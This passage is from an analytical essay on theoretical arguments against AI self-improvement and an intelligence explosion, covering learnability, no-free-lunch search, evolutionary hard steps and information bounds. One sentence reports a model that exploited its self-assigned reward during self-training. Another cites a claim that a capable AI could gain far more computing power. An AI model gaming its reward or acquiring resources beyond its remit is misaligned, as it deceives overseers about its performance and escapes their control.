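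Another possible repair relies on people's ability to follow algorithms. If they can follow any algorithm, then human behaviour includes the inputs and outputs of arbitrary programs, some of which are unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can follow arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is small. They use pen and paper, and a learner that sees what they write down may have an easier task. Leaving the written steps out of the data could make the problem unnatural. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a one-time pad (a random key used only once) without seeing the pad, but this reveals little about the limits of AI. Guerzhoy adds that most of the complicated algorithms people carry out probably already exist as computer code, which can be included in the training data.

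A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others before it sees any data. Convolutional networks learn well from photographs partly because they detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no such preference helps on every problem, but one could still suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a good inductive bias for human-level AI. He also says he has not proved the opposite of the theorem, that learning human cognition is tractable.

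*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. A third possibility seems to be that the general problem is hard but the case evolution faced was not. Guerzhoy makes the same objection to the Ingenia Theorem. Evolution also did not solve AI-by-Learning, because it had no human behaviour to copy. Its success is still some evidence that a physical process can reach human ability without an astronomical amount of computation.

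### Codes that examples do not break

Some functions are hard to learn, and their difficulty doesn't depend on rare worst-case inputs. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that a good enough learning method would break widely used encryption.

RSA encryption shows why. The recipient publishes a large number and an exponent. With the toy values 33 and 3, a sender encrypts the message 4 by dividing $4^3 = 64$ by 33 and keeping the remainder, 31. The recipient has a private exponent, here 7, and recovers the message by dividing $31^7$ by 33, which leaves the remainder 4. With 600-digit numbers, the recipient's program is still short and fast, but nobody has published a feasible way to work out the private exponent from the public values.

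Suppose a learner receives encrypted messages, each labelled with whether the original message was odd or even. These examples don't help a codebreaker, because anyone can make them by encrypting messages of their choice with the public values. But if the learner could predict the labels for new messages even slightly better than chance, a codebreaker could use a known method to recover the full messages from those predictions. So if RSA is secure, no fast method can learn this function from examples, even though a short program computes it.

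Kearns and Valiant extended the argument to other functions, including some that neural networks with only a few layers can compute. A network may therefore be able to represent a function that no feasible training method would find from examples. However, these functions are hard to learn because people designed them to hide a secret. Decrypting RSA messages is also not something people do by intuition, since even a person who holds the private exponent uses a program.

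### Parity

Parity functions are simpler, and they are hard for gradient descent in particular. There is a secret list of positions in a string of bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the listed bits are 1. Suppose the strings have three bits and the list contains positions 1 and 3:

| Bits | Label | Bits | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 101 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 110 | 1 |
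| 011 | 1 | 111 | 0 |

The first bit equals the label in four of the eight rows, and so does each of the others. A learner who guesses that the list is positions 1 and 2 is also right in four rows. Every wrong list scores exactly 50%, even if it differs from the correct one in a single place. Gradient descent follows small improvements, but here a nearly correct list scores no better than any other wrong list. If the strings have 100 bits and the list is long, the training signal is far too weak to follow.

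Ordinary algebra solves the same problem easily. Let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ be 1 for positions on the list and 0 for the others. The example 100, with label 1, shows that $s_1 = 1$. The example 110, also with label 1, shows that $s_1 + s_2$ is odd, so $s_2 = 0$. The example 111, with label 0, shows that $s_1 + s_2 + s_3$ is even, so $s_3 = 1$. For 100 positions, slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough, and solving the equations takes about a million steps.

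This method fails if some labels are wrong, because combining equations also combines their errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of 20 equations is correct only about 50.6% of the time. Nobody knows a fast method for learning long parities from noisy examples, and cryptographers have built codes on the assumption that none exists.

### Training data that include the steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the data show how to work out the answer. If each label is the parity of eight secret bits in a string of 100, a learner who sees only the strings and their labels has about 186 billion possible sets of bits to consider. Suppose each example also gives a running result, starting with the parity of the first two secret bits and then adding the other six one at a time. The first result depends on one of 4,950 possible pairs. Each later result depends on the one before it and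 a single new bit, for which there are fewer than 100 options. The learner can therefore identify the secret bits one step at a time, by checking about 5,500 possibilities in total.

In 2024, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a result of this kind for transformers, the networks behind language models. If the training data include the correct intermediate parities, a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single step of gradient descent. With only the final labels, any training method that relies on gradients of limited precision needs a very large number of steps. They also showed that the transformer can learn efficiently when it has to generate the intermediate results itself, if it has extra data for checking them.

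Eran Malach proved a more general result in 2023. Even a very simple model that predicts the next symbol from a weighted sum of earlier ones can learn any function that a computer can compute efficiently, if the training text records suitable intermediate steps. A computer's individual steps are simple, so a model trained on all of them has only simple rules to learn. However, the text may have to be very long.

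Someone has to supply the steps, though. A complete record of an RSA decryption would reveal the private exponent, so a model that learned from it would have been given the secret rather than discovered it. But people openly write down much of their reasoning in textbooks, proofs and computer programs. AI developers also train models to write out their own steps and reward those that lead to correct answers. This helps when a partly correct method sometimes succeeds, which a long hidden parity does not allow.

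### What trained systems can already do

Models that learn from examples often fail to learn an exact rule. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) reports that transformers trained on addition or multiplication have never generalised perfectly to numbers longer than those in their training data, even with training methods designed for the purpose. An AI agent can avoid this weakness by writing and running a short program that does the arithmetic.

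Van Rooij and colleagues interpret the Ingenia Theorem as implying that existing systems fail even the theorem's own low standard, which is to beat random guessing by a small margin. This is a far stronger claim than that the systems make occasional errors. There are about $10^{143}$ possible replies of 100 characters using only 26 letters and the space. Even if $10^{40}$ of them were sensible replies to a given question, random guessing would produce one only about once in $10^{103}$ attempts. Language models do far better than this, since they give sensible replies to ordinary questions most of the time.

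The theorem describes what happens as situations become ever longer, so success at one length does not refute it. For the same reason, it sets no limit at the lengths people actually deal with. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that rigorous tests keep exposing differences between AI systems and people. These differences are real, but the systems still perform far above chance.

Systems trained on data now hold conversations, write and run working software, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, including VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. Developers trained them partly on human writing and partly by rewarding successful attempts, so they did not have to learn everything by imitation. Systems also don't have to resemble people to be useful in designing AI. Chess engines that beat every human player often choose moves that no human would, and a system that designs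 better networks could work just as differently from a human engineer.

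## Whether good designs are too rare to find

Unlike a learner that can build on human data, a search that starts from nothing depends on good designs being common enough to find. Some critics think capable minds are so rare among possible programs that only luck could produce one. If one program in $10^{1000}$ is intelligent, random picking has almost no chance of finding one. A cleverer search might, but a 1997 theorem seems to show that no search is better than random picking.

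### The no-free-lunch theorem for search

David Wolpert and William Macready considered a finite set of designs and a finite set of possible scores. A searcher tests designs one at a time, never tests the same one twice, and may use the scores it has seen to choose what to test next. Let $f$ be an assignment of scores to designs, and let $d$ be a list of $m$ scores that a searcher might see. The no-free-lunch theorem states that for any two searchers $a$ and $b$,

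$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, b),$$

where the sum covers every possible assignment. Averaged over all assignments, every searcher therefore does equally well.

If three designs, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores. Searcher 1 always tests A and then B. Searcher 2 tests B first, then A if B scored 1 and C if B scored 0.

| A | B | C | Searcher 1 sees | Searcher 2 sees |
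|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each searcher sees each of the four possible pairs of scores exactly twice and finds no score of 1 in two of the eight cases. Searcher 2's strategy gives no advantage because, whatever B scores, A and C each score 1 in half of the remaining cases.

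If exactly one of $10^{30}$ designs is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one, every searcher needs about $5 \times 10^{29}$ tests on average to find it.

Yampolskiy applies the theorem to a universal search over possible minds, arguing that such a search is computationally impossible because we have no information that would narrow it down. François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, drew a broader conclusion in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. No problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, so in his view there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialised for certain kinds of problem.

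### Real scores have patterns

Both arguments depend on averaging over every possible assignment or problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) examines a related theorem about learning from labelled examples. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning two labels, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right. But nearly all of these labellings have no pattern to learn. Each labelling can be written as a string of bits, and the Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. At most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of strings of a given length can be output by a program at least $k$ bits shorter than the string, so fewer than one in $10^{29}$ can be shortened by 100 bits.

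Real data are much more compressible, and very different kinds of data share some of the same structure. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on topics such as airline delays and web page clicks, arranged the numbers as images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned to predict the labels, and part of this success was mathematically guaranteed to carry over to new examples.

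They also argue that, contrary to the common view, a person need not choose a suitable learner for each problem, because a program can test many and keep the best. By a standard bound they use, if a program tests a million candidates on 50,000 examples, there is a 95% probability that the winner's accuracy on new data will be at most 1.3 percentage points below its test accuracy.

Their results concern learning, so they apply to a search over AI designs only by analogy, but a direct argument leads to the same conclusion. Writing down a random list of passes and failures for $10^{30}$ designs would take $10^{30}$ bits. The actual scores come from a procedure that trains and tests each network. An ordinary data centre can store that procedure and all its data, so the scores are very far from random.

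This defeats the appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, but it doesn't prove that a search will succeed. A program that accepts a single 100-character password can be very short, yet its response to a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. Critics need a reason to think that searching for intelligence is like guessing that password.

### The Levin-complexity conjecture

In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user called Squark argues that there is a significant probability that designing artificial general intelligence (AGI) from scratch is intractable.

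Squark argues first by analogy that an AGI would be a "magic wand", because people could delegate any problem to it, and that mathematics often rules out a single method that solves everything. Squark also points to Solomonoff induction, an idealised learning method that considers every program that could have generated the data. If each program is limited to $T$ steps, the induction takes about $T \cdot 2^T$ steps, although a fast method for NP-complete problems would make it feasible under certain assumptions.

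From this Squark conjectures that finding the most intelligent program of a given length takes time exponential in the length, and that intelligent programs have high Levin complexity. The Levin complexity of a string $x$ is

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \big[\,\text{length of } p + \log_2(\text{running time of } p)\,\big],$$

where $p$ ranges over the programs that output $x$. Here $x$ is the AGI's code and $p$ is whatever produces that code. If a 100-bit program produces it in a million steps, its Levin complexity is at most about 120, and Levin's universal search could find it in roughly $2^{120}$ steps.

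Suppose that every sufficiently intelligent program has a Levin complexity of at least 1,000. An 800-bit program that produces one must run for at least $2^{200}$ steps, or about $10^{60}$. Only a longer program, which can have more of the answer built in, could finish sooner.

Evolution is an obvious counterexample to the claim that good designs are too rare to find, since it produced human intelligence with limited resources. Squark replies that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. In an infinite universe, even a very improbable event happens somewhere, and observers exist only on the planets where intelligence evolved (an observer selection effect).

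Squark divides intelligence into an "easy" module, which natural selection can improve in the ordinary way, and a "hard" module, which appeared by luck, perhaps in a chimp-like ancestor. Natural selection then quickly adapted the easy module to the hard one. In this account, engineers would have to copy the hard module from the human brain and could improve only the easy one.

### The commenters' objections

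Squark readily accepted the objection that a problem can be exponential in general and still be feasible at the size needed for human-level intelligence. Squark wrote that settling this would take much more work than "the handwaving I'm doing here".

Another commenter pointed out that random strings have the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity, yet anyone can make one by flipping a coin. Squark answered that the conjecture uses Levin complexity, but a random string has high Levin complexity too. If half of all 1,000-bit programs were intelligent, most of those would be very complex, yet random search would find one in two tries on average. The conjecture therefore has to be about the *simplest* sufficiently intelligent program, and Squark gives no argument about that program beyond the analogies.

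Another problem is that Levin complexity counts only the logarithm of computing time, so even a very long search adds little to it. One commenter calculated that a search taking $2^{100}$ years adds only about 160 to the Levin complexity of its result, while a few kilobytes of input add tens of thousands. A short program could also output code that searches for an AGI and then runs it. This code would have low Levin complexity even if the search took longer than the age of the universe. Squark replied that a good measure of intelligence counts computing time, so a program with such a slow start would not qualify as an AGI.

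Others asked why the argument would not also rule out chess programs. Squark said that these are narrow and don't do anything like Solomonoff induction. But a commenter noted that, at the time, computers were better than people at chess and scheduling and worse than wolves at moving through a jungle. The commenter argued that if the hard step came between chimps and people, the abilities that chimps already have should have been easier to program. In reply, Squark expressed more confidence that a hard step exists than about where it lies.

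### Powerful predictors must be complex

A theorem gives some support to Squark's guess that intelligence requires complexity. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studies programs that read a sequence of bits and predict the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proves that any predictor that can learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of at least about $n$.

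The proof constructs, for each predictor, a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. A program runs the predictor to get its next guess, then outputs the opposite bit. If the predictor guesses 0 at first and afterwards repeats the last bit it saw, the program outputs 101010…. The program consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. Legg also shows that once $n$ exceeds some limit, probably around 1,000, it is impossible to prove that a particular predictor can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to $n$, so the development of very general predictors must become largely experimental.

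However, the sequences that require complex predictors take a very large number of steps to compute. Legg describes one small, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose first $n$ bits some program can produce in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large enough $n$. After seeing $n$ bits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the data. This is far too slow to use in practice, since 100 bits of data require about $2^{202}$ steps.

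A practical predictor has to be much faster, and Legg notes that versions of the theorem hold when complexity includes running time. But an AI doesn't have to learn every sequence up to some complexity, which people can't do. The theorem also doesn't show that complex predictors are hard to find. Gradient descent routinely produces networks with billions of weights, which can be very complex.

### Evolution as a blind search

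Evolution produced intelligence without foresight or intent. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argue that human engineers can therefore probably produce it too. Moravec compares this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines how much observer selection weakens this argument. It compares two hypotheses. If intelligence is not hard to evolve, a smooth path leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligent beings. If it is hard, only one such planet in $10^{1000}$ does. Every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whichever hypothesis is true.

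What this implies depends on how one should reason about one's own existence. According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of some kind, such as all intelligent beings. Under either hypothesis, all intelligent beings that evolved come from planets where intelligence evolved, so our existence favours neither. The self-indication assumption adds that our existence favours hypotheses with more observers. If intelligence is not hard to evolve, $10^{1000}$ times as many planets have observers like us, so this assumption favours that hypothesis by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will find this objectionable, because a factor that large would outweigh almost any biological evidence to the contrary.

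Even under the self-sampling assumption, other animals can provide evidence about how hard it is to evolve intelligence. Observer selection guarantees that each step needed for human intelligence happened at least once, among our ancestors, but not that other lineages also became intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. Evolving these abilities from a primitive nervous system was therefore probably not extremely hard.

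Evolution could still have needed great luck at two steps. The common ancestor already had neurons, whose origin may have been improbable, and no living species except humans has gone from crow-like abilities to human ones.

### The timing of evolutionary steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of human evolution suggests luck. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime, which Carter took as the time available. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it typically takes far longer, the few planets where it evolves in time will mostly be well into their habitable period when it does. Nothing in biology seems to tie the typical time to the life of a star, so Carter concluded that intelligence probably takes much longer than a star's lifetime to evolve.

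His model also limits how many lucky steps there were. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than the planet remains habitable. If evolution needs $n$ hard steps in order, the chance of completing them all by time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. On planets that succeed, intelligence then appears on average after a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the habitable period, which gives the estimate

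$$n \approx \frac{\text{time taken}}{\text{time remaining}}.$$

Earth became habitable about 4.4 billion years ago. If complex life can last another billion years, $n$ is four or five. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) uses a newer climate model in which land plants may survive for up to another 1.86 billion years. That reduces the estimate of $n$ to about 2.4.

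There cannot have been hundreds of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom report economist Robin Hanson's calculation that, with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The steps should also be spread across the planet's history. If human intelligence was the last of seven, the chance that any of the other six happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimps is below 1%.

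But the timing hardly limits how improbable each step was. Hanson imagines people who have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. To us, a lock that normally takes 100 hours and one that normally takes a million years would both seem to take about the same fraction of an hour. Squark's single lucky step is therefore compatible with Earth's timing. With one hard step and a billion years remaining, about 19% of successful planets would produce intelligence as late as Earth did or later.

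Carter's reasoning also assumes that nothing else delayed us. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there were no hard steps. It suggests that complex cells, animals and humans evolved late because each had to wait until slow geological and biological changes made the environment suitable. Steps that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times, in lineages that later died out. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter, and the popular candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly evenly, as his model predicts. But if Mills and colleagues are right, the timing gives no reason to think that evolution was lucky.

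The evidence from evolution counts against the view that intelligence required a long series of improbable inventions, but not against the view that it required one or two. Nor does it show that copying evolution is computationally feasible. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, whereas the fastest supercomputer of the time managed $10^{16}$. They add that engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, perhaps reducing the computation required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

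### Short training code and large amounts of data

Developers have since built broadly capable systems without repeating evolution or copying the structure of the brain. Training a large language model takes about $10^{26}$ operations, trillions of times fewer than even Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate for repeating evolution in a year. The core of the training program can fit in a few hundred lines, and most of the information in the trained system comes from its data.

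This is compatible with high Levin complexity. Ignoring small corrections, a trained system $x$ satisfies

$$Kt(x) \le \text{length of code} + \text{length of data} + \log_2(\text{training steps}).$$

With $10^{14}$ bits of text and $10^{26}$ steps of computation, the data contribute up to 100 trillion bits to this limit and the computation only about 86 bits. The system may be enormously complex, as both Squark and Legg would expect, but developers can collect that complexity in data instead of searching for it. Access to data matters a great deal because a program running in isolation can add very little information to itself.

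Developers still have to find the training code, and random typing would never produce even a few hundred lines of it. They found it by testing changes to earlier programs that already partly worked. A password can't be found this way, because a partly correct guess is rejected just like a completely wrong one. Google's AutoML-Zero project also found working learning algorithms by improving on partial successes, although such algorithms are very rare among the random programs it sampled.

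Squark might reply that the data come from people, so training on them copies the hard module indirectly. That may be partly true, but copying it this way is far easier than reverse engineering the brain, which Squark expected to require a major government project. Systems trained this way have also gone beyond their sources in some areas. Squark cited theorem proving as an example of the creativity that narrow AI lacked, and AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

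One could still hold that these systems use a human-like hard module faster and for longer, and that nobody can design a better one. This claim is difficult to test, because nobody knows how to identify the hard module or measure it separately. Even if it were true, Good's machine could still improve the easy module, which Squark thinks probably has a lot of room for improvement.

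## Whether a system can build something better than itself

Some writers doubt that a system could find a design better than its own, even if good designs are common enough to find. They argue that self-improvement is contradictory, that it cannot add information, or that each step is so much harder than the last that progress stops.

### The proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy sketches a proof that no program can deliberately make itself more capable. Suppose a program R cannot solve some problem X, but R rewrites its own code and the new version solves X. The rewriting was then one of the steps by which R solved X, so R could solve X after all. This contradicts the assumption, so no such rewrite exists. Mahoney (2008) had already listed a similar argument in *Is there a model for RSI?* (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement). He wrote that an agent that could reliably produce or test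 a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart".

The proof relies on an ambiguity in "cannot solve X". If this means that R will never solve X, however long it runs and whatever it builds, the conclusion is true but trivial, because it rules out only rewrites that would let R solve a problem that, by assumption, it never solves.

If it means that R cannot solve X within a certain time, there is no contradiction. For example, R might take 10 hours to solve each problem of some kind, and spend 100 hours writing a version that takes one hour. The new version can then solve a problem within an hour, which R could not. R has to do the rewriting only once, so 1,000 problems take 1,100 hours instead of 10,000. Good's argument needs only this kind of improvement.

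A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* similarly argues that if one AI builds a second and the second does X, then in a sense the first did X too, but in that same sense the programmers of a chess engine already play as well as the engine.

Mahoney's version also mentions testing, but people can often test what they could not produce. A weak chess player can find out which of two engines is stronger by playing them against each other. A few months later, Mahoney announced a formal definition of self-improvement and a "(rather trivial)" program that improves itself, in a message quoted in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008). The definition avoids the ambiguity by comparing what programs achieve after a given number of steps.

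Yampolskiy also suggests that a system might be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel cannot work out how its own brain works. A system that simulated itself completely would need all its memory for the simulation and have none left to record the result. But a system can be improved without a complete simulation. An engineer can speed up one subroutine without understanding the rest of the program, and gradient descent improves networks with billions of weights that nobody fully understands.

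### Mahoney's bound on information

Mahoney's other argument is about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Let $P_1$ be a program that prints an improved successor $P_2$, which prints $P_3$, and so on, without any outside input or randomness. Anyone who has $P_1$ and the number $n$ can reproduce $P_n$ by running $P_1$, then running what it prints, and so on until $P_n$ appears. The instructions for doing this have a fixed length, so

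$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + K(n) + c.$$

Writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. After a million rewrites, the program can therefore contain only about 20 or 30 bits more than the original, apart from the constant $c$. Yampolskiy concludes that a self-improving system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The $\log n$ term is necessary, although Mahoney wrote in a 2008 list that no machine can output one of greater complexity. Peter de Blanc's counterexample is a machine that prints a copy of itself with the model number increased by one. Only finitely many machines are at most as complex as the first model, so some later model must be more complex. The model just before the earliest of these is no more complex than the first, so it printed a machine more complex than itself.

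De Blanc's machine becomes more complex without becoming better at anything. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, accepts the counterexample but replies that this kind of complexity is not what matters. A billion PCs can do far more work than one, yet they are hardly more complex, because describing them only requires adding "a billion of these" to the description of one.

A better program can be simpler. One commenter on the LessWrong post compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, velocity and the Moon's gravity, so it is more accurate and needs less data. A better program has to be more complex only if the current one is already the shortest that performs as well as it does, and the first AI written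 by people is unlikely to be that short.

The bound does matter for one kind of ability, learning to predict every sequence up to a given level of complexity. By Legg's theorem, only a complex predictor can do this when the level is high, so a sealed system cannot raise its level much by rewriting itself. However, an AI doesn't need to be able to learn every such sequence.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, became superhuman at Go and chess by playing against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe.

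As another LessWrong commenter notes, AlphaZero after one game and AlphaZero after $10^{20}$ games have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because their source code differs only in the few characters that specify how many games to play. A trained network with 50 million 16-bit weights would fill 800 million bits, but a much shorter program can regenerate it. Someone who wants to play Go still needs the trained network, because regenerating it takes too long. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time. Levin complexity adds the logarithm of running time, but this would add only about 66 bits for the extra games.

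Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes limited computation into account. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to some data $X$ within $T$ steps, they choose the program $P$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big].$$

The first term is the program's length. The second is the average number of bits needed to record what the program fails to predict. The length of the best program is called the data's epiplexity, and it measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from the data.

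For example, Conway's Game of Life has a few simple rules for switching cells in a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited time could predict everything by applying the rules, but one with less time does better to learn about the shapes that emerge, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, even though the rules don't include them. In this sense, computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which they call very modest. They rely on experiments to argue that real data contain much more. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task.

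### What outside data add

Computation cannot reveal everything. If somebody tosses a coin and hides the result, an AI cannot learn it by building a more intelligent successor.

A language model that trains only on its own text is similarly cut off from new facts. Let $X$ be what the model should learn about, and $Z_t$ the model after $t$ rounds of training. If each new model depends only on the previous one and on chance, then

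$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t),$$

where $I$ measures how much information the model contains about $X$. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) explains that in practice the model usually loses information. Suppose that it correctly uses a rare word in 1% of its answers and then trains on 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains the word, in which case the next model may stop using it. With unlimited samples, the word would stay at 1%. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) likewise finds that pure self-imitation leaves a model where it is in this ideal case, and that collapse is one possible result when samples are limited.

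The inequality no longer applies if training includes a signal that is independent of the model's current state, such as new human data, feedback from an environment or a fixed checker. The rules of the game give AlphaZero such a signal, because they determine who won regardless of what the network predicts. The rules were in the program from the start, so even a sealed computer can contain a useful independent signal. Similarly, a system that designs AI can train a proposed network and measure that network's error on data the system already has. But it cannot learn facts this way that its data don't determine, such as the result of the coin toss.

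Experience with language models broadly fits this account. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and deteriorates elsewhere. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a model rewarded itself for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. This helped at first, but after prolonged training the model exploited the reward and its performance suddenly collapsed. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), models set themselves problems, and how much they could learn from them fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of rising steadily.

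An outside check does not guarantee lasting progress either. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that models trained on programming problems improved and then collapsed, even though an automatic grader scored their programs. The experiments used one family of fairly small models and one simple training algorithm, so other methods may avoid the collapse. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) measures what each round adds to the one before and includes a phase that selects outside samples to add.

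Mahoney's bound excludes such data by definition. In his September 2008 message, he wrote that self-improvement in his sense uses no outside information that was unavailable at the start, so machine learning and human education do not count. Good's machine is not restricted in this way and could read, run experiments and collect measurements. McCabe adds that the input to any real device is so complex that the bound hardly matters.

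### Naam's ceiling

Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* predicts that AI self-improvement is possible but soon levels off. It assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Under that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design one about 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be about 19%, later gains would keep shrinking, and no later AI would be more than twice as intelligent as the first.

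A second post by Naam, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gives the model behind these numbers. An agent of level 1 can build an agent of level 2, which is four times as hard to build as another agent of level 1. If difficulty grows as the square of the level and an agent's work is proportional to its level, an agent of level $L$ does $4L$ units of work and can build a successor of level $\sqrt{4L}$, or $2\sqrt{L}$. Starting from level 2, the next levels are 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and they approach 4. An agent of level 4 would use all its effort to build another agent of level 4.

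But that agent could simply copy itself, as *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects. Naam's formula makes every generation start again from nothing. If each generation keeps the progress already made, the work only has to cover the difference between the two levels squared, so

$$L_{\text{next}}^2 = L^2 + 4L.$$

The table compares the two formulas. This recalculation comes from neither Naam nor *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The last row adds the assumption that computing power grows in proportion to the agent's level, so the work becomes $4L^2$.

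| Model | Start | 1st successor | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each generation starts from nothing | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Each generation keeps earlier progress | 2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| Computing power also grows | 2 | 4.5 | 10 | 22 | 50 |

In the second row, each generation gains about two levels, so growth has no ceiling but the percentage gains shrink. If generations take equally long, Naam is right that difficulty growing with the square of intelligence prevents a runaway in this model. Growth in the third row is exponential, so the assumption of fixed resources matters a lot. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that a capable AI could obtain thousands or millions of times more computing power.

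The essay adds that Good never required unlimited growth, only that improvement continue past the human level. Even Naam's ceiling is four times the level of the whole team that built the first AI. The essay also points out that humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and that although each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, the consequences were enormous.

Naam's own evidence fits poorly with a ceiling that stops improvement after one doubling. Intel used its processors to help design better ones, and Naam notes that the doubling time stayed roughly constant, which he takes as evidence against a sudden takeoff. But a constant doubling time is still steady exponential growth. However, Intel also relied on tens of thousands of people, and processor performance is not intelligence.

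Some forms of self-improvement level off. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes nothing would change, because each new version runs faster but uses the same optimisation methods. A system that can discover new methods need not stop there, although its returns may still diminish. The size of those returns has to be measured from actual engineering progress.

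### Starting from an existing solution

The recalculation assumes that an existing design saves work. Yampolskiy questions this, citing proofs about reoptimisation, which means solving a slightly changed problem when the best solution to the original is already known. The proofs show that this can be as hard as solving the new problem from scratch.

In the travelling salesman problem, finding the new shortest tour after a city is added is NP-hard, even when the old shortest tour is known. A fast method for this reoptimisation could start with three cities, which have only one possible tour, and add the rest one at a time. It would then solve the whole problem quickly, and the whole problem is NP-hard.

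These results assume that the solution must be the best possible at every step and that the method must work for every arrangement of cities. If a slightly longer tour is acceptable, the old one can help a great deal. Suppose the shortest tour is 1,000 km long and the new city is 5 km from one of the others. A detour there and back makes the tour 1,010 km long. If direct routes are never longer than detours, adding a city cannot reduce the length of the shortest tour, so the new tour is within 1% of the best possible.

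## Searching for architectures and learning algorithms by machine

Like an old tour in the traveling salesman problem, an existing AI design is a useful starting point if small changes to it usually have small effects on its score. Since 2016, researchers have run many automated searches for better architectures and learning algorithms, and some have directly measured how often small changes have small effects. An engineer needs less from such a search than is assumed by two theorems that seem to show it is hopeless.

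### What the theorems assume

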